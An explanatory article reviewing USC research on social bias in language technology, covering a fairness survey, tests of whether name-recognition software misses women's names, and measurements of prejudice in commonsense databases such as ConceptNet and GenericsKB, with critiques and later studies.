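# Kristina Lerman and her USC colleagues on social bias in language technology

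## Who did this work, and what did they mean by bias?

Language technology is software that reads, sorts or writes text. It shows social bias when it tends to treat some groups of people differently from others. A program may fail to recognize women's names, store an insult about a profession as a fact, or write in the emotional tone of one group more than another's. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), part of the University of Southern California (USC), measured all three kinds of bias.

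Most software of this kind is built with machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples, called training data, and the program adjusts itself until it reproduces the patterns in them, instead of following rules written by hand. For language, the examples might be news articles in which people have marked every name, or a large number of web pages. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" for a sentence. Named entity recognition (NER) software similarly labels names, for example marking "Florence" as a person or a city depending on the sentence. A language model learns from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which, so it can continue any opening a user gives it; chatbots run on such models. If the training text mentions few women, or mentions them mostly as nurses, these programs have little other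 information about women to learn from.

### Lerman and her colleagues

Kristina Lerman trained as a physicist and spent 27 years at USC, most recently as a Senior Principal Scientist at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), before joining Indiana University's Luddy School, according to Luddy's staff page *Kristina Lerman*. She uses machine learning and network analysis to study how online platforms shape what people see and how they behave. An older ISI profile describes two lines of research. The first covers social media and its harms, such as influence campaigns and polarisation. The second covers how AI systems can learn from biased data, and her group was developing statistical methods to audit such data and build fair models from it.

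Lerman's colleagues wrote two of the ISI studies of language software without her. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), by Ninareh Mehrabi, Thamme Gowda, Fred Morstatter, Nanyun Peng and Aram Galstyan, tests whether name-finding software misses women's names more often than men's. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), by Mehrabi, Pei Zhou, Morstatter, Jay Pujara, Xiang Ren and Galstyan, looks for prejudice in databases of everyday knowledge.

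Lerman wrote *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* with Mehrabi, Morstatter, Nripsuta Saxena and Galstyan. They posted it as a preprint in August 2019 and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021. She has also worked with Morstatter and Pujara on how citations among elite scientists differ by gender, and she co-wrote a 2024 study of whose emotions and moral tone language models reproduce. She was therefore close to the group, but that does not make the findings on names or commonsense databases hers. The survey contains her co-written account of bias in general.

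### A loop of data, algorithms and users

In the survey, Mehrabi and colleagues define fairness in decision-making as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group based on inherent or acquired characteristics. Their standard example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An investigation found that the program wrongly marked African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

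The survey attributes such a skew to a loop. Data shape an algorithm, the algorithm shapes what users see and do, and users then produce the next round of data. In a search engine, for example, people mostly click on the first few results. The engine records the clicks and treats them as a sign of quality, which pushes the top results higher, whatever their merit. The survey cites a 2014 paper by Lerman and Tad Hogg for this, so at least this part of the scheme has roots in her own research.

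Between data and algorithm, bias comes from what goes into the training set. The survey's language example is the commonsense database, a large collection of everyday statements that engineers feed to language software, for which it only cites *Lawyers are Dishonest?*. Mehrabi, Morstatter and Galstyan co-wrote both papers. The survey also reports a plainer case from the text used to train ELMo, an early system for representing words in context. Male entities were nearly three times as common in that text as female ones.

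The part of the loop from algorithm to user covers what the program adds and what people then receive. An example from the survey's discussion of translation fits here, though the survey does not place it on the loop. Joel Escudé Font and Marta Costa-jussà had a system translate "She works in a hospital, my friend is a nurse" and "She works in a hospital, my friend is a doctor" into Spanish. In the sentence about the doctor, the system translated "friend" as *amigo*, the masculine form. The survey says the feminine *amiga* was correct both times, which assumes that "she" and "my friend" are the same person. The English leaves that open, but the criticism still holds because the job should not decide the friend's sex.

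That stereotype probably came from the training data, so the example belongs to two parts of the loop. Software that labels who is doing what in a picture provides a clearer example of bias added by the algorithm. Men filled only 33 per cent of the cooking roles in the training set, and the trained model reduced their share to 16 per cent.

The survey's language example of bias passing from users into data is the way people write. Men and women, people of different ages, and people in different countries use language differently, so a program trained on one site's posts learns the habits of whoever posts there. The same thing happens in formal settings. In Europarl, a large collection of European political text that developers use for translation systems, male speakers produced 67 per cent of the sentences.

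The categories are looser than they look in the diagram. In the first version of the survey, Mehrabi and colleagues put 23 kinds of bias in a single list and showed the loop only in a figure. In the revised version, they sorted the text by the loop's three stretches and dropped several entries, including the bias that arises when researchers please their funders. Both versions include a warning that the kinds of bias are intertwined.

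The survey draws a second distinction that is harder to maintain. It uses "bias" mainly for faults in collecting, sampling and measuring data, and "discrimination" for human prejudice and stereotyping, though it acknowledges that this division is a convention of the field. Commonsense databases fit both categories, because some of the people who wrote the statements in them recorded their own prejudices, and software then uses those statements as data.

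### What the later papers took from it

The survey also lists ten formal definitions of fairness, and two of them matter for the work on names. Write A for the group a person belongs to, Y for the truth and Ŷ for the program's output, with 1 as the favourable answer. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1),

so that both groups get the favourable answer equally often. Equal opportunity requires the same equality only among people for whom the favourable answer is correct:

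P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

These two rules can conflict when a bank makes loans. If one group of applicants repays more often than the other, a lender who approves every good borrower and nobody else satisfies the second rule and breaks the first. The survey also cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that, except in special cases, a risk score cannot both correspond to the same probability for every group and treat the groups alike among people with the same outcome, so someone has to choose between these goals.

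In the name-recognition paper, Mehrabi and colleagues choose statistical parity. Every name they insert into a sentence stands for a person, so Y is always 1 and the two rules above are equivalent. Any gap between the shares of men's and women's names that the software finds breaks both. The paper's only explicit use of the survey is to cite it, in the section on related work, as a taxonomy of fairness and bias.

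The commonsense paper takes more from the survey, which Mehrabi and colleagues cite for the two terms they base their measurements on, prejudice (a negative view of a group) and favouritism (a positive one). The survey uses these terms to describe decisions, such as whether a court releases a defendant, while the commonsense paper applies them to database entries, such as one that links lawyers with dishonesty. Adding such an entry is not a decision about anyone, so calling the entry harmful requires an account of harm that does not depend on a decision.

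### Three ways to be harmed

Zeerak Talat and Su Lin Blodgett describe allocative harm in their reference article *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025). It occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource from some groups. Their example is content moderation that disproportionately penalises posts in African American English, which may keep its speakers from participating fully online.

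Representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, including through stereotypes, demeaning language and erasure, whether or not anyone is later refused a job. Large language models, for instance, routinely misgender transgender and non-binary people in the text they write. The commonsense paper is an attempt to quantify representational harm, which it divides into stereotyping, denigration, under-representation and failures of recognition.

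The third kind is unequal quality of service, in which the technology works better for some people than for others. For example, voice assistants may mishear Black users more often than white users. These errors can do more than make people repeat themselves. In a 2023 experiment that Talat and Blodgett cite, Black participants who used such assistants showed more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than white participants did. Talat and Blodgett count effects like these as a separate, psychological kind of harm.

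Under this scheme, software that misses women's names primarily harms women by serving them less well. Whether it also erases them is a matter of interpretation, and the literature has been inconsistent. Five years earlier, Blodgett and three other co-authors had counted unequal performance as a form of representational harm, and they classified the name-recognition paper that way.

### The objection from Blodgett and colleagues

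That earlier work, *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), is the best-targeted criticism of the whole field. Blodgett and her colleagues read 146 papers on bias in systems that process written language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", then followed citations in both directions to catch what the search had missed. For each paper, they recorded the stated reason for caring about bias and the technique used to measure or reduce it.

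The papers' motives and methods often failed to match. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, typically the fear that stereotypes in the software would one day distort the sorting of job applications. Only four proposed any way to measure or reduce such harm. Twenty-three gave a vague motive or none. About a third showed no moral concern and focused on the software's performance instead. Blodgett and colleagues found that even when the motive was clear, authors often didn't explain who would be harmed, how, or why it was wrong.

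They argue that "bias" is a moral word. To call a system's behaviour biased is to say that it ought to behave otherwise, and a number alone cannot show that. The same difficulty arises in the survey that Lerman co-wrote, which discusses an image search for women chief executives. The search returned few women, at a time when women ran about 5 per cent of the largest American companies. Lerman and her co-authors say it is "worth considering" whether this was a fault in the software or an accurate picture of an unequal world, but they do not take the question further.

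Blodgett and colleagues use African American English to illustrate the approach they want instead. Several studies had found that software for detecting offensive language gives higher scores to tweets with features of that dialect. Some of those studies go beyond reporting the gap and say that it may get the dialect's speakers' posts removed, spread a low opinion of how they talk, and push them to write differently. Blodgett and colleagues would also discuss the long history of treating the dialect as bad English. They ask researchers to draw on scholarship about language and social hierarchy, to state their moral reasoning openly, and to start from the experience of the people affected.

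Even if all this is right, the bare measurement can still be useful. Other people can check a difference in error rates, including people who disagree about why it matters, and Blodgett and colleagues credit the papers they criticise with "vital groundwork". The problem is reporting the measurement without explaining why the difference matters.

Blodgett and colleagues' criticism applies unevenly to the ISI papers. The survey, which covers machine learning at large, is not among the 146 papers they reviewed. The name-recognition paper is, and they did not class it as vague. It defines bias exactly, as a difference between the sexes in how often the software goes wrong. It says little about harm, noting only that faulty name recognition can have implications for other tasks that rely on it, without identifying who would be harmed or tracing the effects through any of those tasks. The commonsense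 paper, which appeared a year after the criticism and cites it, specifies which kind of harm it means before counting anything. This is a real improvement, although the paper still relies on automatic classifiers to recognise that harm in a sentence.

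## Do name-recognition systems miss women's names more often than men's?

In 2019, Mehrabi and colleagues tested five name-recognition programs on American baby names and found that they missed women's names more often than men's. Later tests with other names and newer software have had mixed results, and in a large one on hospital notes, the software did slightly better on women's names. The results seem to depend largely on which names researchers choose and how they count errors.

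### Nine sentences and 139 years of names

Mehrabi and colleagues used the names of American babies born from 1880 to 2018. The list comes from the Social Security Administration, though they call it census data, and it gives the number of girls and boys who received each name in each year. They put the names into nine templates. The first is the name alone, and the others add a short statement about the person, such as "is going to school", "is eating food" or "is a nurse". Template 4 adds "is a person", which explicitly identifies the name as a person's.

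They ran the sentences through five models from three widely used software libraries: Flair, CoreNLP 3.9, and the small, medium and large models of spaCy 2.1.

Because every name in the test stands for a person, the paper's standard of statistical parity means equal miss rates for the two sexes. The miss rate is the share of personal names that a program fails to label as persons. A weakness of this design is that a program could get a perfect score by labelling every capitalised word a person.

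### Three errors, counted in two ways

A program can lose a name by giving it the wrong label, as when it marks Charlotte as a place, or by giving it no label at all. Mehrabi and colleagues call any miss a Type 1 error, a wrong label Type 2 and a missing label Type 3, so Type 1 is the sum of the other two. They calculate each error separately for the two sexes in each year, in an unweighted and a weighted form. For Type 1 these are

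unweighted error = Σ I(label of n ≠ PERSON) / |N|

weighted error = Σ freq(n) · I(label of n ≠ PERSON) / Σ freq(n).

N is the set of girls' (or boys') names in that year, and the sums run over every name n in N. I equals 1 if the program missed the name and 0 otherwise, and freq(n) is the number of babies with that name. For Types 2 and 3, only the condition inside the brackets changes.

The unweighted and weighted errors can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys are born in a year, and each sex has only five names. The program misses Charlotte, the name of 600 girls, and Roman, the name of 50 boys. The unweighted error is one name in five, or 20 per cent, for both sexes, but the weighted error is 60 per cent for girls and 5 per cent for boys.

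The weighted figure better reflects how many people the software fails, and Mehrabi and colleagues consider errors on popular names more serious. But a few very common names can account for most of that figure.

### What the five models did

On template 4, all five models had higher weighted errors for female names on every type of error Mehrabi and colleagues counted. The unweighted errors were also higher for female names, with four marginal exceptions. Results were similar for the sentence about eating food, with three exceptions, and the researchers report a similar pattern for the other templates.

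It is hard to say how big the gaps were, because the paper presents them mainly in graphs of error by year and has no table of their average size.

The names themselves tell us more. These are the five most common names of each sex that Flair got wrong for babies born in 2018, again on template 4:

| Girls' name | Babies | Flair's label | Boys' name | Babies | Flair's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
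| Charlotte | 12,940 | place | Christian | 6,509 | miscellaneous |
| Sofia | 7,621 | place | Jordan | 4,646 | place |
| Victoria | 7,089 | place | Roman | 4,364 | miscellaneous |
| Madison | 7,036 | place | Kaiden | 2,832 | place |
| Aurora | 4,785 | place | King | 2,579 | none |

The five girls' names belong to about 39,500 babies and the five boys' names to about 20,900. So even where Flair makes the same number of mistakes for each sex, those mistakes affect nearly twice as many girls as boys.

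Mehrabi and colleagues also compared older and newer releases of four of the models, and coined the term "version bias" for bias that arises from an update. When spaCy's medium model went from version 2.0 to 2.1, its weighted error rose, on average about twice as much for female names as for male ones, though not every spaCy update made things worse. CoreNLP's total error did not change between versions 3.8 and 3.9, but the newer version left fewer names unlabelled and gave more of them a wrong label. For example, version 3.8 left June and Isabel unlabelled, while version 3.9 marked June as a date and Isabel as "miscellaneous". The increase in wrong labels affected female names more. Mehrabi and colleagues suspect that developers had pushed the software to label more words, which raises its score on ordinary tests that contain many places and organisations.

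### Other names give other answers

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, ran a similar test at Twitter with far fewer names. They chose 123 first names, about 15 for each sex in four groups that they label Black, Hispanic, Muslim and White. They put the names into sentences that mention three people, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". Two of their six models were the small and large versions of spaCy 2.1, which Mehrabi and colleagues had also tested. This is how often the two models correctly labelled each group's names as persons:

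| Names | Small model, female | Small model, male | Large model, female | Large model, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Hispanic | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Muslim | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The small model did worse on female names than on male names in every group. The large model did better on female names in three groups and equally well on both in the fourth, which is the opposite of what Mehrabi and colleagues found with the same release.

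Mishra and colleagues chose names typical of each group and weighted them equally, while the earlier study used the national list and weighted each name by how many people have it. The earlier study is therefore the better guide to how many American women had names that the 2019 software missed, but it doesn't support a general claim that women's names are harder for software to recognize.

Differences between ethnic groups were mostly larger than those between the sexes. The small spaCy model recognised white male names 77 per cent of the time and Black male names 35 per cent. Mishra and colleagues also trained a model on word representations whose developers had adjusted them to remove gender and ethnic associations. It still recognised white female names 96 per cent of the time and Black female names 70 per cent.

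Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested software that removes personal information from text. When such software misses a name, the person named is harmed because the name stays visible. They put 1,359 first names of New York children into 32 templates taken from customer-service chats. Amazon's tool missed 23.7 per cent of female names and 25.6 per cent of male names, while Google's missed 39.8 per cent of female names and 33.1 per cent of male names. Both differences were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Microsoft's Presidio, which ran on a newer spaCy model, missed about a quarter of each. Race again mattered more than sex. Google's tool missed 63 per cent of Black girls' names and 44 per cent of Asian boys' names, compared with 25 per cent of white boys' names.

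When Mansfield and colleagues used the full names of members of Congress instead, the overall miss rates fell to between 7 and 13 per cent. Surnames evidently help the software recognize names, and Mehrabi and colleagues inserted only first names, so their test probably exaggerates how often the same software would miss a person's name in ordinary text.

Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, used full names and much more realistic text. Hospitals must remove patients' names from records before sharing them, and often use software to do it. Xiao and colleagues took 100 real discharge records as templates and filled them with names from 16 sets, which varied by sex, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. They made ten copies of each record for each set, or 16,000 notes in total, and used them to test nine tools, including newer models from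 spaCy and Flair. All nine did at least as well on female names as on male names.

They measure a gap using recall, the share of names that a tool finds, which is one minus the miss rate. They take the size of the difference between each group's recall and the recall for all groups together, then average these differences. If a tool finds 96 per cent of women's names and 94 per cent of men's, overall recall is 95 per cent and each sex differs from it by one point, so the measure is 0.01, half the actual gap.

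For gender, the nine tools scored between 0.000 and 0.013, so the largest gap was roughly 2.6 percentage points. For race, the scores went up to 0.045 and were higher than the gender scores in eight of the nine tools. The ninth, a rule-based program called Philter, scored zero on both. But only 23 per cent of what Philter marked as names were names, a fault that a test made up entirely of people's names cannot detect.

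### Names that are also places

All five girls' names in Flair's list of errors are also the names of cities. Part of the gap in 2019 may therefore exist because American parents have made several city names very popular for girls. Mehrabi and colleagues did not separate such names from the rest.

Names with a second meaning are harder to recognise. The tools that Mansfield and colleagues tested missed 42 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent of other names. Egypt, Asia and Malaysia, all given to girls, were among the hardest names in the New York data. In the Twitter study, even the model with the most equal results across groups often mislabelled Jana and Santiago as places.

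Second meanings may not fully explain the gaps between groups. Xiao and colleagues checked this for race by testing only first names with other meanings, such as Sydney and June for white people, Cleveland and Kenya for Black people, and Long and Young for Asian people. If ambiguity were the whole cause, the racial gaps should have largely disappeared, but they persisted, and in eight of the nine tools the groups stayed in roughly the same order. Similarly, when Mansfield and colleagues compared individual names, the tools missed Georgia, a name associated with white people, 25 per cent less often than Egypt, a name associated with Black people.

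Xiao and colleagues kept sex constant in their test of ambiguous names, so it cannot settle the question for gender. A direct check would be to rerun the baby-name test without names that are also places and see whether the gap remains. Even if the gap disappeared, the software would still have failed, because "Charlotte is a person" is clear to a human reader. Missing a woman's name also affects her just as much when a city shares it.

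### Is the training data to blame?

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that the models' training data contain fewer distinct female names than male ones. They counted how many distinct names from the baby-name list appear in CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5, two collections of text with marked names that developers use to train Flair, spaCy and many other models. The training part of CoNLL-2003 contains 1,810 female names and 2,506 male ones, so 42 per cent are female, and the share in OntoNotes 5 is the same. In the baby-name list, 62 per cent of distinct names are female.

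This count doesn't reflect how often each name appears. When Mishra and colleagues counted mentions in the same CoNLL training text, the imbalance was much greater. Their female names appear 47 times and their male names 323 times.

Yet how often a name appears in the training text is a poor guide to whether a model recognises it. The white male names appear 148 times and the white female names 17 times, but one of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained on this text recognised both about 97 per cent of the time. That model also used GloVe, a set of word representations built from web pages, and probably learned women's names from it.

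Mehrabi and colleagues did not test their explanation by retraining a model on more balanced text. Xiao and colleagues came closer to such a test by giving spaCy and another tool, NeuroNER, further training on clinical notes that they had filled with names from all 16 sets. They then tested both tools on new names. SpaCy's recall rose from 62 to 95 per cent, and NeuroNER's score for racial gaps fell from 0.044 to 0.019. When the extra training used only popular names, spaCy's recall reached just 74 per cent and its racial gap widened.

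So training on a variety of names does help, particularly with race. The gender scores did not improve. They rose from 0.003 to 0.012 in spaCy and from 0.005 to 0.007 in NeuroNER. Both tools had almost no gender gap to begin with, so this is weak evidence against the explanation for 2019.

### Language models

Large language models can now do the same job from a written instruction. Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the names in their 16,000 notes, and it found 98 per cent of them. First names with other meanings hardly affected its performance. A small but statistically significant difference between women's and men's names remained, with a score of 0.006.

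In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison of feminine and masculine names to newer models. They filled clinical notes with computer-generated names from several languages and measured the models' recall on those names. This design is much closer to that of Xiao and colleagues than to the nine short templates.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of name recognition. The researchers gave 12 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, short passages containing names from two lists. Each passage would make sense whether the name belonged to a person or a thing. The first list holds the 100 most popular girls' names and the 100 most popular boys' names in America over the past century. Eleven of the models recognised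 at least 96 per cent of these names, and the twelfth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 87 per cent.

The second list holds about 12,000 real but mostly uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of something that is not a person. Canad resembles a country, Versache a company and Adomite a mineral. The same eleven models' recall dropped to between 59 and 86 per cent on these names. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 recognised only 12 per cent of them. Human volunteers also found such passages difficult, and correctly identified about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. Two Gemini 3.0 models, which Pham and colleagues added later, did better, reaching 92 to 93 per cent on the full list.

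Pham and colleagues do not break their results down by gender, and nobody seems to have rerun the original nine templates on current language models. Their list of popular names includes Charlotte, Victoria and Madison, three of the names that Flair labeled as places in 2019. The high recall on that list is encouraging, but recall weights all 200 names equally, so a model that missed Charlotte every time would lose only half a percentage point.

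## Do commonsense databases store prejudice as fact?

Some entries in commonsense databases are plainly prejudiced. One sentence in GenericsKB calls Chinese people a very reclusive group, and one triple in ConceptNet lists brainwashing as a use of churches. How common such entries are is much less certain. In 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues estimated this with two automatic classifiers. When they checked the classifiers against human raters, the raters saw no prejudice in about two-thirds of the statements that one classifier had marked as prejudiced.

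### Two collections of everyday statements

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began collecting commonsense statements from the public at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, according to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*. ConceptNet stores each statement as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (dog, HasA, tail), and has 36 core relations.

Most of ConceptNet now comes from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers edit. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) count over 21 million triples, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary. The rest come from Open Mind Common Sense, online games that get players to supply common knowledge, and expert-made sources.

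GenericsKB holds about 3.4 million whole sentences gathered from existing text. Each is a generic, a blanket statement about a category, such as "Tigers are striped". Linguists disagree about what generics mean, and Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam and two co-authors write in *GenericsKB* (2020) that they aim to collect generics, not interpret them.

### How to score a statement about a group

Mehrabi and colleagues chose 329 target words for origin, gender, religion and profession, such as "Mexican", "grandfather", "Muslim" and "lawyer". They took 321 of them from StereoSet, a dataset used to test language models for stereotypes. They then collected over 100,000 ConceptNet triples that contain a target, and about 30,000 sentences about a target from a filtered, higher-quality part of GenericsKB.

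They turned the triples into sentences using a fixed wording for each relation, so (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America". They then masked the group words, because a classifier that had picked up a prejudice against a group might otherwise mark harmless sentences about that group as negative.

Two classifiers then labelled every sentence positive, negative or neutral. The first, VADER, uses rules to judge sentiment, the tone of the sentence. The second is a language model trained to judge regard, how favourably the sentence portrays the group. Sentiment and regard can differ, as in "The nurse comforted the dying man", which contains a grim word but portrays the nurse favourably.

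For each target t, the overgeneralisation score for prejudice is

O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t),

and the score for favouritism, O⁺(t), uses positive statements instead. Disparity is the variance of these scores across all m targets:

D = (1/m) Σ (O(t) − Ō)²,

where Ō is the average score. Mehrabi and colleagues calculate disparity in coverage in the same way, with the number of statements about t in place of O(t).

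Suppose a database has 200 statements about lawyers, 20 of them negative, and 50 about bakers, 2 of them negative. Lawyers score 10 for prejudice and bakers score 4. The average score is 7 and each profession is 3 points from it, so the disparity in prejudice is 3² = 9. The average number of statements is 125 and each profession is 75 from it, so the disparity in coverage is 75² = 5,625.

### What the classifiers found

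Of the ConceptNet statements, 4.5 per cent were classified as positive or negative in sentiment and 3.4 per cent in regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5 and 38.6 per cent. By regard, "CEO" leaned positive and "politician" negative, while "psychologist" scored high on both positive and negative regard. "Sharia" leaned negative in both databases.

Coverage was very uneven. Some targets had no statements and others had thousands, up to about 6,000 in GenericsKB. The standard deviation was about 376 statements in ConceptNet (variance 141,538) and 488 in GenericsKB (variance 238,277), larger than the averages of about 300 and 90.

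This unevenness also affects the prejudice scores. At least one target in GenericsKB scored 100 per cent for negative regard, compared with a maximum of 17 per cent in ConceptNet. But a target with only one sentence can only score 0 or 100 per cent, and it counts as much towards the variance as a target with 6,000 sentences. Some of the larger disparity in GenericsKB may therefore come from targets with few sentences.

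The highest of the four overall figures appeared in the headline of *'That's Just Common Sense'*, a USC news item by Gruet (2022), which reported bias in up to 38.6 per cent of the "facts" used by AI. A subheading left out "up to" and described more than a third as biased. The figure represents about 11,000 of the 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that the researchers had picked because they were about the target groups, and it includes favourable sentences. For ConceptNet, which Gruet calls the most widely used database, the corresponding figure was less than a tenth as high. Gruet gives this lower figure further down and says that the biases were both favourable and unfavourable.

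### Do people agree with the classifiers?

Mehrabi and colleagues admit that their classifiers make mistakes, but defend using them with two checks. First, they paid crowdworkers to label about 1,000 ConceptNet statements and over 500 from GenericsKB, with three people judging each. The sentiment classifier matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time in ConceptNet and 70 per cent in GenericsKB, while the regard classifier matched them 75 and 61 per cent of the time. Second, they compared the classifiers with a simpler method that looks for words from a fixed list.

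When many statements are neutral, overall accuracy can be high even if the method detects prejudice poorly, so these results are for prejudice alone. Precision is the share of statements the method marked as prejudiced that the raters also considered prejudiced. Recall is the share of statements the raters considered prejudiced that the method found.

| Method | GenericsKB precision | GenericsKB recall | ConceptNet precision | ConceptNet recall |
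|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Word list | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Both classifiers found more of the prejudice than the word list did, so the second defence holds, though a word list is a weak baseline. The first defence is weaker. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of statements a method marked for each one the raters marked. For prejudice, regard marked about 2.4 times as many statements as the raters did in GenericsKB and twice as many in ConceptNet, where sentiment marked only half as many. For favouritism, regard's false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out, so its count was about right even though many individual labels were wrong.

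The recall figures may also be too high. Mehrabi and colleagues chose a sample with plenty of positive, negative and neutral statements. They presumably used the classifiers' own labels to do this, since no one had rated the statements yet. If so, the sample would include too few statements that the classifiers had labelled neutral, which is where missed prejudice would turn up. The raters also disagreed among themselves, with agreement of 0.50 for GenericsKB and 0.38 for ConceptNet on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

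### Definitions, homonyms and true statements

The paper's appendix shows phrases from the negative statements about "british", including "barking mad", "actual bodily harm" and "accident and emergency". These are British expressions and were probably in the data because Wiktionary labels them as British, not because anyone was criticizing British people. The news item nonetheless lists British people among the groups discriminated against.

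Robyn Speer, who then maintained ConceptNet, had described a similar fault in a May 2020 post on the *ConceptNet blog*. Speer explained that offensive associations had come in from Wiktionary definitions. A dictionary can say that a word is an insult and explain what it means, but ConceptNet kept only the link between the insult and the group, so looking up an ordinary word could bring up hateful synonyms. Version 5.8 left out definitions that Wiktionary labels as offensive, but Mehrabi and colleagues had used version 5.7. Users of the database were therefore exposed to some of the prejudice they found, although the people who wrote the definitions may only have been recording it.

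The triple in the paper's title, (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), is also a weaker claim than "lawyers are dishonest". RelatedTo works in both directions and records only that two words are related in some way. The triple could have come from the definition of a slang word for a crooked lawyer.

Some targets are ambiguous. The list of professions includes "drawer" and "model", and the list of origins includes "Turkey". Speer and colleagues explain that ConceptNet puts its terms in lower case and often doesn't separate a word's different meanings, so a search for the country will also bring up the bird. The religion list includes "Jihad" and "Bible", which are not groups of people.

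Even a statement that is about the group can be both negative and true. A score based on tone counts both "weaker sex" and "cervical cancer" as negative phrases for "female", although the first is a prejudice and the second is a disease that a medical program should associate with women.

Mehrabi and colleagues hold that an ideal set of statements would contain neither prejudice nor favouritism, and that "lawyers are dishonest" overgeneralises because it implies that all lawyers are. But generic statements like this don't usually imply "all". Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly* that "birds can fly" is an acceptable generalisation although penguins and newborn birds cannot. However, they also note that commonsense databases rarely list the exceptions. A program that has only the sentence "lawyers are dishonest" may well apply it to every lawyer.

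In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of bias in databases of this kind, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) argue that a database can be biased even if its facts are true. A database that lists only male US presidents is accurate, but a program that uses it to make predictions will predict that women cannot or will not become president. They would prefer predictions to be based on the world as it should be. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about using true statements to make predictions about people, but not to count the statements themselves as prejudice, because the same list is harmless in a program that answers history questions.

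Disparity in coverage has a similar problem. It falls to zero only when every target, whether "she", "American" or "handball player", has the same number of statements, and nobody needs a database like that. It would make more sense to ask whether each group has enough accurate statements for the software's purpose, or to compare coverage with some outside figure. Kraft and Usbeck describe a study that compared the places covered by DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, with where the world's people live. Several countries and continents were under-represented.

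The news item also says that women are "seen more negatively than men", but Kraft and Usbeck summarise the same research as finding no significant difference between the sexes. In the paper, Mehrabi and colleagues describe both "female" and "male" as overgeneralised, which doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### From the database to the models

Mehrabi and colleagues next tested two programs that had learned from ConceptNet. One, COMeT, is the early language model GPT trained further on ConceptNet triples. Given a subject and a relation, it writes the object, so it can add new triples to the database. The researchers gave COMeT every target with each of 34 relations and kept ten answers for each combination, which produced about 112,000 statements. These included (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (muslim, Causes, terrorism). On average, about a quarter of the statements about a religious target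 showed negative regard.

The second program writes short stories. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on sentences from ConceptNet and another commonsense database, ATOMIC. It wrote 12,000 sentences from about 3,000 openings such as "People are discussing about people from Germany". For some religious targets, up to 60 per cent of the sentences were negative. Without the same test on plain GPT-2, nobody can tell how much of this negativity came from the databases.

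In the news item, Pei Zhou, one of the researchers, says that such models tend to amplify the bias in their data, and Zhou's colleague Jay Pujara says that a little bias can strongly affect them. The figures seem to support this. For the average target, 5.1 per cent of ConceptNet's statements were rated positive or negative in sentiment, compared with 37.4 per cent of COMeT's. For regard, the shares were 4.0 per cent for ConceptNet and 21.8 per cent for COMeT.

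But these shares come from very different sets of statements. People who contributed to ConceptNet wrote what they liked, and nobody had to say what Muslims cause. COMeT had to produce ten answers to that question and to 33 others, whether or not a sensible one existed. Some of its answers are also mistakes. *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers* (2021), which examines later models of the same type, lists "co-occurrence misreadings" among their common faults. COMeT's answer (policeman, Causes, death) might be an example, if "policeman" often appeared near "death" in its training data. A fair test of amplification would compare the two sources on the same targets and relations.

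### What happened when they filtered the data

Mehrabi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by removing every ConceptNet triple that either classifier had marked as positive or negative and retraining COMeT on the neutral ones. Crowdworkers then judged about 1,000 triples from each version of COMeT, with three people rating each triple for neutrality and quality (whether it was valid common sense).

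| Share of COMeT's triples, in per cent | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Good quality according to people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

According to the human raters, the filter on average made the triples more neutral but lowered their quality by slightly more. The results varied widely by category. For professions, neutrality rose from 57.0 to 62.2 per cent and quality did not fall. Quality fell most for origin, from 41.0 to 30.1 per cent. Differences between targets mostly shrank, but for religion the variance in neutral sentiment rose from 69 to 104.

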